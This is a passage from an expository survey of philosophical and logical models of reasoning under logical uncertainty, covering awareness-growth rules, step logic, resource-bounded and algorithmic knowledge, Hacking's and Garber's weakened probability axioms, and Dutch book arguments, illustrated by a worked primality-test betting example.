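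Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences. The agent must maximize expected utility both before and after the discovery, and must rank gambles over familiar outcomes the same way each time. The discovery also must not change how the agent ranks two acts that differ only in the old states. Each state assigns one of the known outcomes to every known act, so two acts and two outcomes give four states. Discovering a third outcome raises the number to nine, while discovering a third act raises it to eight, because each old state splits in two.

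The rule also covers an agent that learns of a connection it had thought impossible. Karni and Vierø mention the French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not knowing that mosquitoes bred in the water and spread yellow fever. The new rule allows a credence to rise from 0, which conditioning cannot do.

States of this kind need not be consistent with arithmetic. Whatever n is, "the box pays $100" and "the box pays nothing" are both possible descriptions of what taking the box would lead to, so an agent can give each a credence of 1/2. It can do so only because the states leave out the digits of n, which in effect hides the digits from the agent again, as with Good's accomplice.

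The rule also does not provide a probability that the planner needs. Suppose the agent knows about the full test and then hears of the quick check for the first time. The state in which n is composite splits into one where the check would expose n and one where it would not. Karni and Vierø's rule requires the agent's credence that n is prime to stay at 1/2, but it does not determine how to divide the other half between these two states. The division matters because running the $2 check before the $16 test saves money on average only if the check exposes more than a quarter of the composites.

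Karni and Vierø acknowledge the gap but deny that it is specific to their theory, since ordinary Bayesian theory does not specify an agent's initial credences either. This is a fair defence of the rule as a consistency condition. But the agent must still get the missing credence from somewhere else, and an agent that has only just heard of the quick check may have little basis for choosing one.

Keeping the ratios fixed is also not always sensible. If Zoe learns that foxes prowl at night and that frightened hens lay fewer eggs, she should lower her credence in an egg by more than the rule allows. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that the principle has exceptions.

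Karni and Vierø (2016) extend the theory to agents that expect to discover something they cannot yet imagine. Such an agent assigns a credence to making a discovery of this kind, and a utility to outcomes that it cannot describe and that may not exist. Zoe, for example, could allow for unpleasant discoveries before she had heard of foxes.

### Decision trees that grow

Even these theories assume that a modeller can describe the enlarged set of states. Hammond (2026) drops this assumption in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*. A decision tree sets out an agent's choices and the events that may follow them, and Hammond lets the tree grow in ways that nobody can describe in advance. At each decision, the agent removes the branches it can no longer reach, adds any new possibilities it has thought of, and chooses the best act in the revised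 tree.

Hammond's main example comes from Homer. Sailors who have not heard of the Sirens think they are choosing between a short route past an island and a long detour. The sorceress Circe tells Odysseus about the singing that lures sailors to their deaths, which adds an outcome to the decision tree. She then adds two options, first blocking everyone's ears with wax, and then blocking everyone's except Odysseus's and tying him to the mast. Hammond shows that the agent can extend its utilities and credences to each larger tree. In his trees, an agent that conditions on nothing new having happened gets back its original credences, as in reverse Bayesianism. He grants that Steele and Stefánsson's exceptions show the limits of considering only changes of this type.

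Hammond also lets the agent replace a branch of the tree with a single number when the branch is too complicated to analyse. This number, called a subjective evaluation, estimates the expected utility that a full analysis would have found. Chess programs similarly evaluate positions that they cannot search to the end of the game, in some cases by playing out many random continuations and averaging the results.

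In the primality bet, suppose the agent does not want to work out what to do if n passes the quick check. The full analysis given earlier valued its position at that point at $70.67. If the agent guesses $70, starting with the quick check looks worth 3/4 × $70 + 1/4 × $60 − $2 = $65.50, which is better than the $64 from going straight to the full test. Any guess above $68 leads to the same choice. (The single-step rule in effect guesses $66.67, which is too low.)

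A subjective evaluation comes closer than anything else in this family of models to a belief about an unsettled logical fact. The credences and payoffs in a branch determine by arithmetic what a full analysis would find, and the agent is guessing at that result. But the agent can't tell from a single number whether the analysis is worth doing. If it guesses $70 because it is sure of that figure, analysing the branch is worth nothing. But it might guess $70 because it thinks $60 and $80 are equally likely. The analysis would then be worth $3, because the agent would go straight to the full test if it found $60.

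### Awareness and the five requirements

Awareness models with arithmetic built into their worlds fail the first requirement because they do not allow intermediate credences for unsettled logical facts. They also fail the second, which is to allow such credences for the results of computations not yet run, because those results are logical facts too. The output of a correct primality test follows from the digits of n and the steps of the test, so the agent's credence that the test will print "prime" is also 0 or 1.

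To represent a change of belief, the modeller can add "n is prime" to the awareness set when the test ends. The agent then explicitly believes what it previously believed only implicitly, but its credences stay the same, and so does its choice between the box and the $60. The model also doesn't represent the computation the test required. Karni and Vierø's rule does change credences, but it applies to new options and outcomes, not to the results of a calculation.

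An agent whose awareness depends only on concepts believes every consequence of its beliefs that it can express, however remote. If awareness instead means being able to work out the answer, the modeller can require the awareness set to contain "n is composite" whenever it contains "7 divides n". But a general rule that the set must contain every easy consequence of its members is open to the collapse argument, because a chain of easy steps can lead to a remote consequence.

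Checking whether an agent has the concepts in a sentence is quick, so concept-based awareness is easy to use. The set of sentences that an agent can work out is harder to determine, because somebody must first establish which sentences belong to it, for example by specifying the agent's algorithm. Hammond's trees meet the fifth requirement best, because an agent can stop planning wherever the effort becomes too great and use an estimate instead. However, it must still decide how much effort to put into the estimate.

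## Counted reasoning steps and knowledge algorithms

An awareness set can record what an agent has worked out, but not how much reasoning that took. Several logicians and computer scientists have built models in which reasoning takes time. Some count the inferences an agent makes, while others describe the procedure an agent runs to answer a question and treat its knowledge as whatever that procedure returns.

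### Beliefs with a clock

The computer scientists Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis developed step logic in the late 1980s. At each step, the agent believes whatever it can derive from its beliefs at the previous step by applying a rule once, together with anything it has just observed. Suppose that at step 0 an agent in the primality bet believes that the digits of n add up to 2,253, along with the four "if" sentences needed to conclude that the box is worthless. At step 1 it believes that the digit sum is a multiple of 3, at step 2 that n is, at step 3 that n is composite, and at step 4 that the box is worthless. If it has to choose at step 3, it may choose badly because it hasn't yet reached that last conclusion.

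The agent also has a belief about which step it has reached, which it replaces at every step. In a common example from this literature, due to Drew McDermott, a villain ties Nell to a railway line and Dudley has to work out how to save her. A perfect plan is useless if the train arrives before Dudley finishes it, so he has to keep track of the time he spends planning. The agent can also notice that it has not reached a conclusion. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis use this to model someone who reasons that they have no older brother because they would know by now if they did. An agent in the primality bet can notice that it has not yet settled whether n is prime, but it does not learn from this how many more steps it needs or which answer is more likely.

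In step logic every applicable inference happens at once, so the agent never chooses between them. In 2002 Natasha Alechina and Brian Logan described a slower reasoner, which follows its logic perfectly but only after a delay. In one version it adds at most one new belief at each clock tick. They showed that such an agent can safely be treated as omniscient for some purposes, but not for predicting when it will believe something. In later work with colleagues, they checked whether systems of reasoning agents could reach a conclusion within given limits on time, memory and communication. This helps a designer who already knows which conclusion to look for. In *The effort of reasoning*, Smets and Solaki object that in a 2009 logic by Alechina and Logan, the agent moves between states by inference, but the logic doesn't specify what those moves consist of.

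Logicians seemed to have a choice between agents that know every consequence of what they know and agents that need not know any. In the 1990s, Ho Ngoc Duc took a different approach by adding an operator meaning "after some course of thought". An agent that knows p and "if p then q" may not know q, but there is some course of thought after which it does. This describes a competent agent without making it omniscient. However, the operator does not distinguish a moment's thought from a century of calculation, which a planner needs to do.

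### How steps add up

Bjerring and Skipper put a number on Duc's operator. They write ⟨k⟩Bp for "the agent believes p after some k steps of reasoning", where a step is one application of a rule from a fixed list. (They use the letter n, which here stands for the number in the primality bet.) The agent may leave open any impossible worlds at all. The model then works out which beliefs the agent could reach:

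1. It takes each world that the agent leaves open and finds that world's k-expansions. A k-expansion of an impossible world lists everything the original lists, and may add sentences that the rules can derive from it in k steps.
2. It chooses one expansion for each world. Together, the chosen worlds make up a state of belief that the agent could reach.
3. ⟨k⟩Bp is true if p is true at every world in at least one of these reachable states.

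Suppose a world contains "if n is prime, the box pays" and "the box does not pay". One of its 1-expansions adds "n is not prime". Another adds "the box does not pay and the box does not pay", which is valid but wastes a step. A possible world already contains all its consequences, so its only expansion is itself.

The main theorem says that an agent can reach a conclusion from several premises in the number of steps needed to reach each premise, added together, plus the steps needed to get from the premises to the conclusion. For example, if an agent can come to believe p after 1 step and "if p then q" after 2, it can come to believe q after 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps, the last of which is modus ponens. The proof assumes that extra premises never invalidate an inference, so work on one premise cannot undo work on another. The total is an upper limit because two premises may share steps.

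An agent in this model can believe p and "if p then q" without believing q. But ⟨1⟩Bq must then be true, which means the agent can come to believe q in one step. Bjerring and Skipper describe competence without omniscience in this way. The collapse argument does not apply, because a chain of a million easy inferences leads only to a conclusion that the agent could reach in a million steps. That is far beyond what an agent can easily reach if it can easily manage three steps. With complete rules and no limit on steps, the agent can reach everything that an omniscient agent believes.

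The count can understate the work when an agent reasons by cases. Suppose an agent considers two worlds possible. One lists "7 divides n" and "if 7 divides n, n is composite", and the other lists the same two sentences with 11 in place of 7. The agent believes neither that 7 divides n nor that 11 does. Yet it can come to believe that n is composite after one step, because one step is enough in each world. With a thousand such worlds, the count would still be one, but anyone doing the reasoning would have to go through a thousand cases.

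### Reasoning on a budget

Bjerring and Skipper treat all steps alike and do not explain why reasoning stops. *The Effort of Reasoning* (Solaki 2022) specifies how much of each resource, such as time or memory, each rule uses. Experiments suggest, for example, that people find it easier to infer q from "if p then q" and p than to infer "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q". The agent starts with a given amount of each resource. It can apply a rule only if the rule is available to it and it has enough of every resource, and the model subtracts the amounts used each time.

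Solaki's example is a puzzle about two children, a and b, who both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either knows if their own forehead is muddy. Child b says no. Child a should now be able to work out that a is muddy, because if a were clean, b would have seen no mud and said yes. Suppose a has 5 units of time and 7 of memory.

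| Stage | Latest conclusion | Time left | Memory left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | If I am clean, b does not say no | 5 | 7 |
| Turn the "if" sentence around (costs 5 time, 2 memory) | If b says no, I am muddy | 0 | 5 |
| Apply modus ponens (would cost 2 time, 2 memory) | None, because a has no time left | 0 | 5 |

Child a knows that b said no and has now worked out what follows if b says no, but runs out of time before combining the two. The child could have inferred "I am muddy" in time from "if I am clean, b does not say no" and "b said no" in a single step, if that rule was available and took no more than 5 units of time. So success depends on which inferences an agent tries first, and an agent that does not yet know the answer may not know which to try.

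The numbers here are only illustrative. Smets and Solaki acknowledge that existing experiments support ranking the rules by difficulty but not assigning them precise values. In the model, reasoning also uses up memory just as it uses up time, although people can often reuse memory after finishing a line of reasoning.

A budget limits how much an agent can compute, but it doesn't determine whether computing is worthwhile. In the primality bet, an agent with $20 to spend on computing can afford the full test whether the certain payment is $60 or $70. But if no other test is available, it should buy the test only when the payment is $60.

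### Short proofs that are hard to find

Counting steps assumes that a conclusion with a short derivation is easy to reach. In 2006, Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets turned a related idea into a test for omniscience. A theory of knowledge passes if, for every claim of the form "the agent knows F" that it makes valid, F has a proof in the theory whose length is at most a fixed polynomial in the claim's length.

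Standard logics of knowledge fail this test, given the usual assumptions about computational complexity, because "the agent knows F" is only a few symbols longer than F, while the shortest proof of F may be far longer. Justification logics pass it. Their claims have the form "t is the agent's reason for F", where t records the steps that lead to F, so a claim to know a theorem that takes many steps to prove must be long enough to describe those steps.

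Proof length still does not measure the work of finding a proof. Suppose that n is the product of two 250-digit primes. Anyone who has the two primes can prove that n is composite by multiplying them, which a computer can do in a moment. Finding them is far harder, and for most numbers of this size it is beyond any ordinary computer using known methods. (The faster tests for primality can show that n is composite without finding its factors.)

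Soysal (2023), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, objects to Bjerring and Skipper that a conclusion one step away may be hard to reach, because the agent has too many possible steps to search through or never thinks of applying the right rule. A conclusion with a very long derivation may also be easy because the agent remembers it. Soysal therefore looks at how long the agent would take to answer, using whatever method it has.

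### Knowledge as an algorithm's answer

Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi had proposed a model of this kind in 1994. At any moment, an agent has some data and a knowledge algorithm, and it knows the sentences to which the algorithm answers "Yes" instead of "No" or "?". Nothing so far prevents the algorithm from being wrong. A knowledge algorithm is sound if it meets two conditions:

- If it answers "Yes" to a sentence, the sentence is true in every world the agent considers possible.
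- If it answers "No", the sentence is false in at least one of those worlds.

A sound algorithm never gives a wrong answer, but it can still be useless, since one that always answers "?" is sound. Halpern and Pucella (2005), in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, point out that with sound algorithms the model becomes a special case of the awareness approach. Unlike the general approach, it specifies where the awareness set comes from.

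The quick check in the primality bet is a sound knowledge algorithm. When asked whether n is composite, it answers "Yes" if it finds a small divisor and "?" otherwise. In this model, a "?" leaves the agent without the knowledge it was looking for, and the logic treats it the same as a "No". But a planner learns something from a "?", because a number that passes the quick check is more likely to be prime.

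The original model also sets no limit on how long the algorithm can run, as long as it eventually stops. Halpern, Moses and Vardi suggested requiring it to finish within a set time, or splitting a longer computation over several successive states. Duc developed the first suggestion in 2001, with one operator for what an agent can reliably answer within a given number of time units and another for what it can answer eventually. Duc's agents can fall back on a general theorem-proving method, so they can eventually prove anything provable in their system. Soysal considers this too strong a requirement for knowledge, because people can know a theorem from an expert without being able to prove it.

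### Believing what one can easily compute

Soysal uses the time limit to define belief. An agent believes a sentence if its algorithm would answer "Yes" within a short time, typically a few seconds, and it knows the sentence only if the answer is also correct. Suppose Ola has never thought about the number 38,624. She knows it is composite, because she can see at once that it ends in 4. If she would need three weeks to establish that 38,629 is prime, she does not yet believe it is prime.

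On Bjerring and Skipper's account, an agent asked about an easy consequence of its beliefs infers it and then believes it. Soysal replies that the agent already believed it. On this view, believing something is largely a matter of being ready to act on it. For example, someone who believes that there is beer in the fridge will go there when they want a beer. An agent that needs only a moment's calculation before acting on a sentence is ready to act on it.

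An agent that has two beliefs in this sense may not believe even a simple combination of them. Suppose the time limit is four seconds, and an agent needs two seconds to confirm p, two to confirm q and one to combine them. It believes p and q separately, but if it has to confirm each of them afresh, it does not believe "p and q", because that takes five seconds. Soysal requires a logically competent agent to say yes to the combination eventually, and proposes a limit on the extra time this can take. Because these delays can add up, the requirement does not make the agent omniscient.

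Soysal also brings back impossible worlds. The agent leaves open every world that contains all the sentences the agent can easily compute to be true and no sentence it can easily compute not to be true. As the agent gets better at computing, fewer worlds remain. This fits the idea that learning rules out possibilities, which the original algorithmic model had given up.

### From describing a computation to pricing it

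Suppose that the full test of n takes a million steps. In Bjerring and Skipper's model, the agent can come to believe the correct answer, prime or composite, after a million steps. A modeller who knows the answer can write down the correct sentence about what the agent can come to believe, but the agent choosing whether to run the test does not know the answer. What a million steps would yield from given beliefs is itself a logical fact. The model therefore replaces uncertainty about n with uncertainty about where the agent's reasoning will lead, and the agent still needs credences about that.

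Bjerring and Skipper's language can express uncertainty of this kind. One impossible world could list "I will believe that n is prime after a million steps" and another could list the same sentence with "composite". But such worlds can list anything, so the model does not connect these sentences to what the steps would produce. Solaki's model leaves out agents' thoughts about their own reasoning.

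The obvious way to add credences is to weight the worlds, which suits Solaki's model better than Bjerring and Skipper's. Suppose n is composite, and the agent gives weight 1/2 to a world that lists "n is composite" and 1/2 to one that lists "n is not composite". Both worlds also list the digits of n and the rules of arithmetic. In Bjerring and Skipper's model, reasoning adds sentences to worlds but never removes a world. Once the agent has derived "n is composite", both worlds list it, so the agent's credence in it is 1. But its credence in "n is not composite" is still 1/2, so the two credences add up to 1.5. Solaki's model removes a world when an inference directly contradicts a sentence that world lists. The remaining weight can then be rescaled to 1, as in ordinary conditioning.

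Solaki's model ranks worlds by plausibility instead of assigning them probabilities. An agent can find it more plausible that n is prime than that it is composite, but the ranking does not measure how much more plausible, and the value of running the full primality test depends on that difference. *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (Solaki 2021) leaves probabilistic reasoning to future work and suggests two ways to include it. One is to use a known correspondence between plausibility rankings and certain models of conditional probability. The other is to build on a 2020 paper in which Skipper and Bjerring applied their approach to degrees of belief, aiming to avoid omniscience while still letting the laws of probability constrain rational credences.

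So theorists have combined credences with limited reasoning. But to estimate the value of a computation, an agent needs more specific credences. Before it starts reasoning, it must have credences about which result the computation will reach and what that result would imply about the payoffs.

Soysal mentions in a note that the algorithm could return numbers between 0 and 1 instead of "Yes" and "No". An agent could then query its algorithm about both "n is prime" and "the full test will print 'prime'", but nothing yet requires the two answers to agree. If the algorithm returned 0.5 for one and 0.7 for the other, the agent would be treating a perfectly accurate test as unreliable.

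Putting weights on Soysal's worlds has a similar problem. If the agent's algorithm returns "?" for both "n is prime" and "n is composite", some of the worlds it leaves open list both sentences. Soysal notes that a richer language, in which the agent can reject the claim that both sentences hold, would remove such worlds. The modeller would need the same kind of language to remove worlds that list both "the full test prints 'prime'" and "the box pays nothing".

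### Randomized tests

A model of algorithmic knowledge can supply a probability for the result of a computation when the algorithm makes random choices. Halpern and Pucella consider an eavesdropper who guesses encryption keys at random. If there are a million possible keys, the messages use one of them, and the eavesdropper makes a thousand guesses, then by their theorem the chance of reading an otherwise unreadable message is below 0.2%. This probability comes from the random choice of guesses, so it requires no uncertainty about logic.

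Their example, Michael Rabin's primality test, mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. Each round picks a random number and uses it to test n. The algorithm always answers "Yes" if n is prime, and answers "Yes" at most half the time if n is composite. It is therefore not sound, but repeating it makes a mistake as unlikely as one wants.

Halpern and Pucella treat a "Yes" as evidence. They take the probability of that answer if n is prime and its probability if n is composite, and weight each hypothesis by its share of the sum. If a prime always gets a "Yes" and a composite gets one with probability 1/2, a "Yes" gives a weight of 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 to n being prime. They stress that this weight is not the probability that n is prime, which also depends on how likely n was to be prime before the test. One "Yes" raises a credence of 1/100 only to about 1/50.

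They decline to assume such a starting credence for n. Their model could not provide a useful one anyway, because the credence would have to be 0 or 1, as in the standard model. In the primality bet, the agent takes its starting credence of 1/2 from the list, so it can price the test. Suppose each round costs $2, a composite n has exactly a 1/2 chance of passing each round, and the agent stops testing and takes the $60 as soon as n fails.

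| Most rounds it will run | Credence that n is prime if it passes them all | Expected payoff | Expected cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | $65.00 | $2.00 | $63.00 |
| 2 | 4/5 | $72.50 | $3.50 | $69.00 |
| 3 | 8/9 | $76.25 | $4.75 | $71.50 |
| 4 | 16/17 | $78.13 | $5.88 | $72.25 |
| 5 | 32/33 | $79.06 | $6.94 | $72.12 |

The best plan is to run up to four rounds and take the box if n passes them all. After four passes, a fifth round would have a 1 in 34 chance of exposing n. Exposing it would save the agent $60, so the round is worth about $1.76, which is less than its cost.

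The calculation needs a starting credence, which comes from the list, and the probability that a composite number passes a round, which comes from a theorem about composite numbers. Counting the algorithm's steps would give only its running time.

### Results on the five requirements

The basic versions of these models have no credences, so they fail the first two requirements, which are intermediate credences for unsettled logical facts and credences for results linked to payoffs. The probabilistic extensions add credences, but the agent still has to get its starting credences from somewhere else.

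The models do much better on the third requirement, a rule for how beliefs change when a computation ends and what resources it uses. Step logic describes what the agent believes at each moment while it is reasoning. Solaki's model records the resources each inference uses, and could represent the agent using fewer if the quick check makes the full test unnecessary. However, without credences in the two outcomes, it cannot be used to calculate the plan's average resource use.

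Soysal's model comes closest to meeting the fourth requirement, that the agent not miss obvious consequences. If the quick check finds that 7 divides n, and the agent can work out within a few seconds what this implies about the box, then in Soysal's model the agent already believes that the box is worthless. In Bjerring and Skipper's model, the agent could reach that conclusion in a few steps, but nothing ensures that it takes those steps before choosing.

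The fifth requirement is that the method take less work to use than the computation it judges. Recording a time limit or the resources a computation needs takes little work. Finding out whether an agent could reach a given conclusion in k steps can take much more, because it may require searching through the possible derivations. If ten different inferences are available at every step, there are a million possible sequences of six steps. In general, the way to find out what a knowledge algorithm would answer is to run it, but the agent was trying to decide whether that computation was worth doing.

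## Probabilities that respect only known logic

Knowledge algorithms and step counting don't give a planner its starting credences, and unrestricted impossible worlds allow almost any credences. A more conservative approach keeps the probability axioms but requires the agent to respect only the logical relations it has established, such as that n cannot be both prime and composite. The agent may be uncertain about the rest.

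### Hacking's weaker axioms

Ian Hacking's "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967) proposed probabilities that respect only known logic, in reply to Savage's worry about the digit of π. Hacking distinguished three positions a person may be in when facing a mathematical question. The person may have a method that takes more effort than the answer is worth, the person may know of no method, or no general method may exist, as with the question of whether a given program ever stops. Telling the person to work out the answer first would waste effort in the first case and wouldn't help in the other two.

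Hacking also compared a person multiplying in binary with a newcomer to the London Underground. Each can be unsure of something that has a definite answer, which they could find with some effort. Standard probability theory can represent the traveller's uncertainty but not the multiplier's.

The standard axioms refer to what is logically true. Hacking's refer to what the agent knows to be logically true. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives their content as follows:

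- If the agent has learned that a sentence is a logical truth, its credence in it is 1.
- If it has learned that a sentence is a logical falsehood, its credence in it is 0.
- If it has learned which sentences express "A or B" and "A and B", its credence in "A or B" is its credence in A plus its credence in B, minus its credence in "A and B".

Suppose an agent has credences in A, B and C, and C is in fact "A or B". Until the agent notices this, it may have any three credences, even a lower one in C than in A. Once it notices, its credence in C must be at least as high as its credence in A or in B, and no higher than their sum. If it then discovers that A and B are incompatible, its credence in C must equal the sum of its credences in A and B.

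In Hacking's strict sense of knowledge, someone can know p, know "if p then q", and know how to use modus ponens, yet not know q because they have never thought of putting the two together. In the primality bet, the agent knows that n is either prime or composite and not both, so its credences in the two must add up to 1. It does not know which, so each credence can be 1/2.

### Who can make the agent lose?

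The usual argument for the probability axioms concerns bets. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, an agent with credence q in a claim should be willing to take either side of a bet that costs q times some stake and pays the stake if the claim is true. If the agent's credences break the axioms, a bettor can combine such bets into a "Dutch book", a set of bets on which the agent loses whatever happens.

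Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 that n is prime and 0.7 that n is composite. For each claim, a bettor sells it a $70 ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. The agent pays $140 and gets back $100, so it loses $40. The bettor needs no information about n to do this. A parallel argument concerns accuracy: credences are at fault if some alternative is closer to the truth in every world. By the usual measure, squared error, credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are closer than 0.7 and 0.7 whether n is prime or composite (0.50 against 0.58).

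Suppose an agent has a credence of 1/2 in each of "n is prime" and "n is composite". If n is composite, a bettor can charge the agent $50 for a ticket that pays $100 if n is prime. The ticket pays nothing in any logically possible world, so buying it is a sure loss under the standard argument. But the bettor has to know that n is composite, because if n were prime, the bettor would profit by buying the ticket from the agent instead. A bettor who had seen how a coin landed could exploit a credence of 1/2 in heads in the same way, and nobody takes that as a reason to avoid credences of 1/2 in coin tosses.

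Hacking answers that a sure loss shows a fault only if it occurs in every world the agent has not yet ruled out by observation or reasoning. Pettigrew develops this answer and supports it with a non-mathematical case. The activist Stokely Carmichael later took the name Kwame Ture. On a common philosophical view, no possible world contains one without the other, but someone who has never heard of the name change is not irrational to bet as if Carmichael and Ture were two people.

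Mahtani, in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, instead finds fault with accepting bets that would lose under any interpretation of the claims involved. By this standard, the agent at 1/2 is also not at fault, since "n is prime" would be true if "prime" meant something else. The agent may be at fault, however, if the claim includes the axioms of arithmetic, because "If these axioms hold, n is composite" can be true under every interpretation, however long its proof.

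The agent that assigns probability 1/2 to "n is prime" will still lose to a bettor who has tested n. Whether it should have run the test itself depends on the stakes. If the ticket pays $10, the agent loses $5, which is less than the $16 the full test would have cost. If the bettor sells it four such tickets, it loses $20, and the test would have been cheaper. The agent can also protect itself for free by refusing to bet or by treating the offer as evidence, since a bettor who has tested n and wants to sell tickets on "n is prime" has probably found that it is composite. The sure-loss argument assumes that the agent always takes either side at the same price, which rules out both options.

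The post *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* reports a related objection, that these arguments assume enough processing power and so may not apply to beliefs at ordinary times. One can also limit the bettor's computation. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) models fair bets on unproved mathematical statements and discusses arbitrage by traders with limited computation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) build a theory on such a limit in *Logical Induction*.

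Hacking considered a bet that pays only when somebody finds out the answer, which for some mathematical questions may never happen. Suppose one $100 ticket pays if somebody finds a run of a thousand 7s in π, another pays if somebody proves there is none, and an agent prices them at $40 and $30. If one ticket were sure to pay, a bettor could buy both for $70 and collect $100. But the bettor may wait forever and collect nothing, so the argument doesn't show that the prices must add up to $100. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* likewise concludes that for bets that may be undecidable, the argument supports only weaker rules, which permit ordinary probabilities without requiring them. This problem doesn't affect the primality bet, because the full test always finishes.

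### Giving an implication its own credence

Garber took up logical uncertainty in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience* (1983) to solve a puzzle about scientific evidence. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein proposed general relativity, yet the anomaly counted in the theory's favour. A scientist who is already certain of the anomaly can't raise their credence in the theory by learning of it. Garber's explanation was that the scientist instead learns that the theory implies the anomaly, which requires them to have been uncertain of the implication beforehand.

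Garber allows for this uncertainty by treating probability theory as a "hand-held calculator" for particular problems instead of a "scientific robot" that can express everything. The user enters only the sentences that matter to the problem and treats each as a basic sentence, including those of the form "A implies B". The probability axioms then place no limit on the credence in any single implication.

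A basic sentence with no connection to anything else would be little use, so Garber adds one condition:

Cr(A and B and "A implies B") = Cr(A and "A implies B")

In words, the agent gives no weight to cases where A is true and implies B but B is false. This condition does not require logical omniscience. Garber proves that some credences satisfy it and the probability axioms while giving every implication a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except those from a tautology to a contradiction.

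Suppose the agent in the primality bet has added up the digits of n and got 2,253. It vaguely remembers that digit sums can reveal divisors, but not how. Its credences might be these:

| | n is composite | n is prime |
|---|---|---|
| A digit sum of 2,253 implies that n is composite | 0.2 | 0 |
| It does not imply this | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The agent is certain of the digit sum, so Garber's condition requires the 0. The agent's credence that n is composite starts at 0.5. If it learns the implication holds, it keeps only the top row, and its credence rises to 1. If it learns the implication does not hold, its credence falls to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the box is worth $62.50. Before looking up the rule, the agent can calculate that doing so is worth 0.8 × $62.50 + 0.2 × $60 − $60 = $2.

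Garber's condition still allows learning the implication to either raise or lower the credence in the theory. In Garber's numerical example, a scientist is certain of the evidence and has a credence of 0.4 in the theory, 0.4 in the implication, and 0.3 that both are true. Learning the implication therefore raises the credence in the theory to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If the credence that both are true were 0.06 instead, with the other weights adjusted to keep both starting credences at 0.4, the same discovery would lower the credence in the theory to 0.15. Garber acknowledges that the account still needs to be checked against history, to see whether scientists had credences that would make such a discovery raise their confidence in the theory.

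In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson argues that solutions like Garber's have serious internal difficulties and cannot solve the puzzle about old evidence, and that the standard theory solves it straightforwardly. A planner can use Garber's device without settling that dispute, because the planner needs only a credence in the implication and a way to update on it.

### When the discovery was not on the list

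Garber preferred conditioning to an alternative he found in the work of I. J. Good, in which coherence is only a long-term goal. On that view, an agent that learns that A implies B raises its credence in B given A to 1, then adjusts its other credences to restore coherence. Garber objected that the agent could do this by raising, lowering or keeping its credence in A, and that the theory gives no reason to choose one of these over the others.

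Jeffrey's *Bayesianism with a Human Face* gives an example of how this comes about. Someone has a credence of 0.3 in A and 0.8 in B, and no definite credence in "A and B". The axioms allow this, and require only that any credence in the conjunction lie between 0.1 and 0.3. Then the person discovers that A and B are incompatible. The two credences sum to 1.1, so at least one has to change, but the axioms do not determine which.

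Conditioning can't be applied directly here, because the person had no credence in the sentence they have discovered to be false. Pettigrew's rule for such cases is to act as if one had weighted all the worlds one had not ruled out, in some way that fits one's existing credences, and then to discard the worlds just ruled out and rescale. He shows that an agent whose plan for updating breaks this rule is open to a sure loss across the two times. (Hacking had already noticed that the axioms govern credences only at a single time, so a rule for changing them needs an argument of its own.)

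In Jeffrey's example, the rule narrows the new credence in A but doesn't determine it. If the person had implicitly given "A and B" a weight of 0.1, the new credence in A is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. If the weight was 0.3, all of A's credence came from cases where B was also true, so the new credence in A is 0. The rule also allows any value in between.

### A limited stock of sentences

The philosopher Haim Gaifman published a theory in 2004 that centers on the limits of the agent's language. At any time, the agent has credences only in a finite set of sentences and the combinations it can form from them with "and", "or" and "not". These credences obey the probability axioms, but logical relations that depend on sentences outside the set do not constrain them. As the agent reasons, it adds sentences, which may force it to revise its credences.

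Suppose an agent's stock contains only the first and last sentences of the earlier five-sentence chain, "the digits add up to 2,253" and "the box is worthless". The agent can be certain of the digit sum and still assign probability 1/2 to the box being worthless. But if it adds the steps in between and is certain of each "if" sentence, the axioms require it to be certain that the box is worthless. The same happens with Garber's condition if the agent is certain of every implication in the chain. So the collapse argument still applies inside the stock, and an agent avoids omniscience only by keeping some of the steps out.

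Pettigrew considers the objection that a smaller kind of omniscience remains, because an agent must be certain of whatever is true in all the worlds it has not ruled out. He replies that an agent cannot have ruled out every world where a sentence is false without realizing it. The chain suggests that it can, because each of the five sentences rules out only some of the worlds where the box is worth something, but together they rule out all of them. An agent that accepted the sentences on five different days might never have combined them, like the person Hacking described who knows p and "if p then q" but not q.

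If we follow Hacking and allow this person a credence of 1/2 in q, a bettor who knows only how "if" works can make a sure profit of at least $50. The bettor sells the person tickets on p and on "if p then q" for $100 each and buys a ticket on q for $50, where each ticket pays $100 if its sentence is true. So an agent that is allowed to overlook easy consequences among the sentences in its stock cannot also be safe from every bettor who understands those sentences.

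### Hiding the number, or measuring the incoherence

In 2012, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane compared three strategies for applying personal probability to mathematics. One, used by Hacking, Garber and Gaifman, is to relax closure. The other two keep the standard axioms.

One can hide from the reasoner which quantity it is reasoning about, as Good did with the accomplice. Seidenfeld and colleagues use the example of estimating 2/π by Monte Carlo methods, or repeated random trials. A suitable trial is to drop a needle on a floor whose boards are as wide as the needle is long, because the chance that the needle crosses a gap is 2/π. A reasoner told only that the chance is unknown can start with spread-out credences and condition on the results. After 1,000 drops, its estimate will usually be within 0.03 of the truth. Under the standard axioms, a reasoner who knows that the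 chance is 2/π has nothing to learn from the drops.

The reasoner has to ignore useful information. Anyone who knows that π lies between 3.14 and 3.15 can work out in a minute that 2/π lies between 0.634 and 0.637, which is far more precise than an estimate from 1,000 drops of a needle. But to use this fact, the reasoner has to know which number it is estimating, and the original problem returns.

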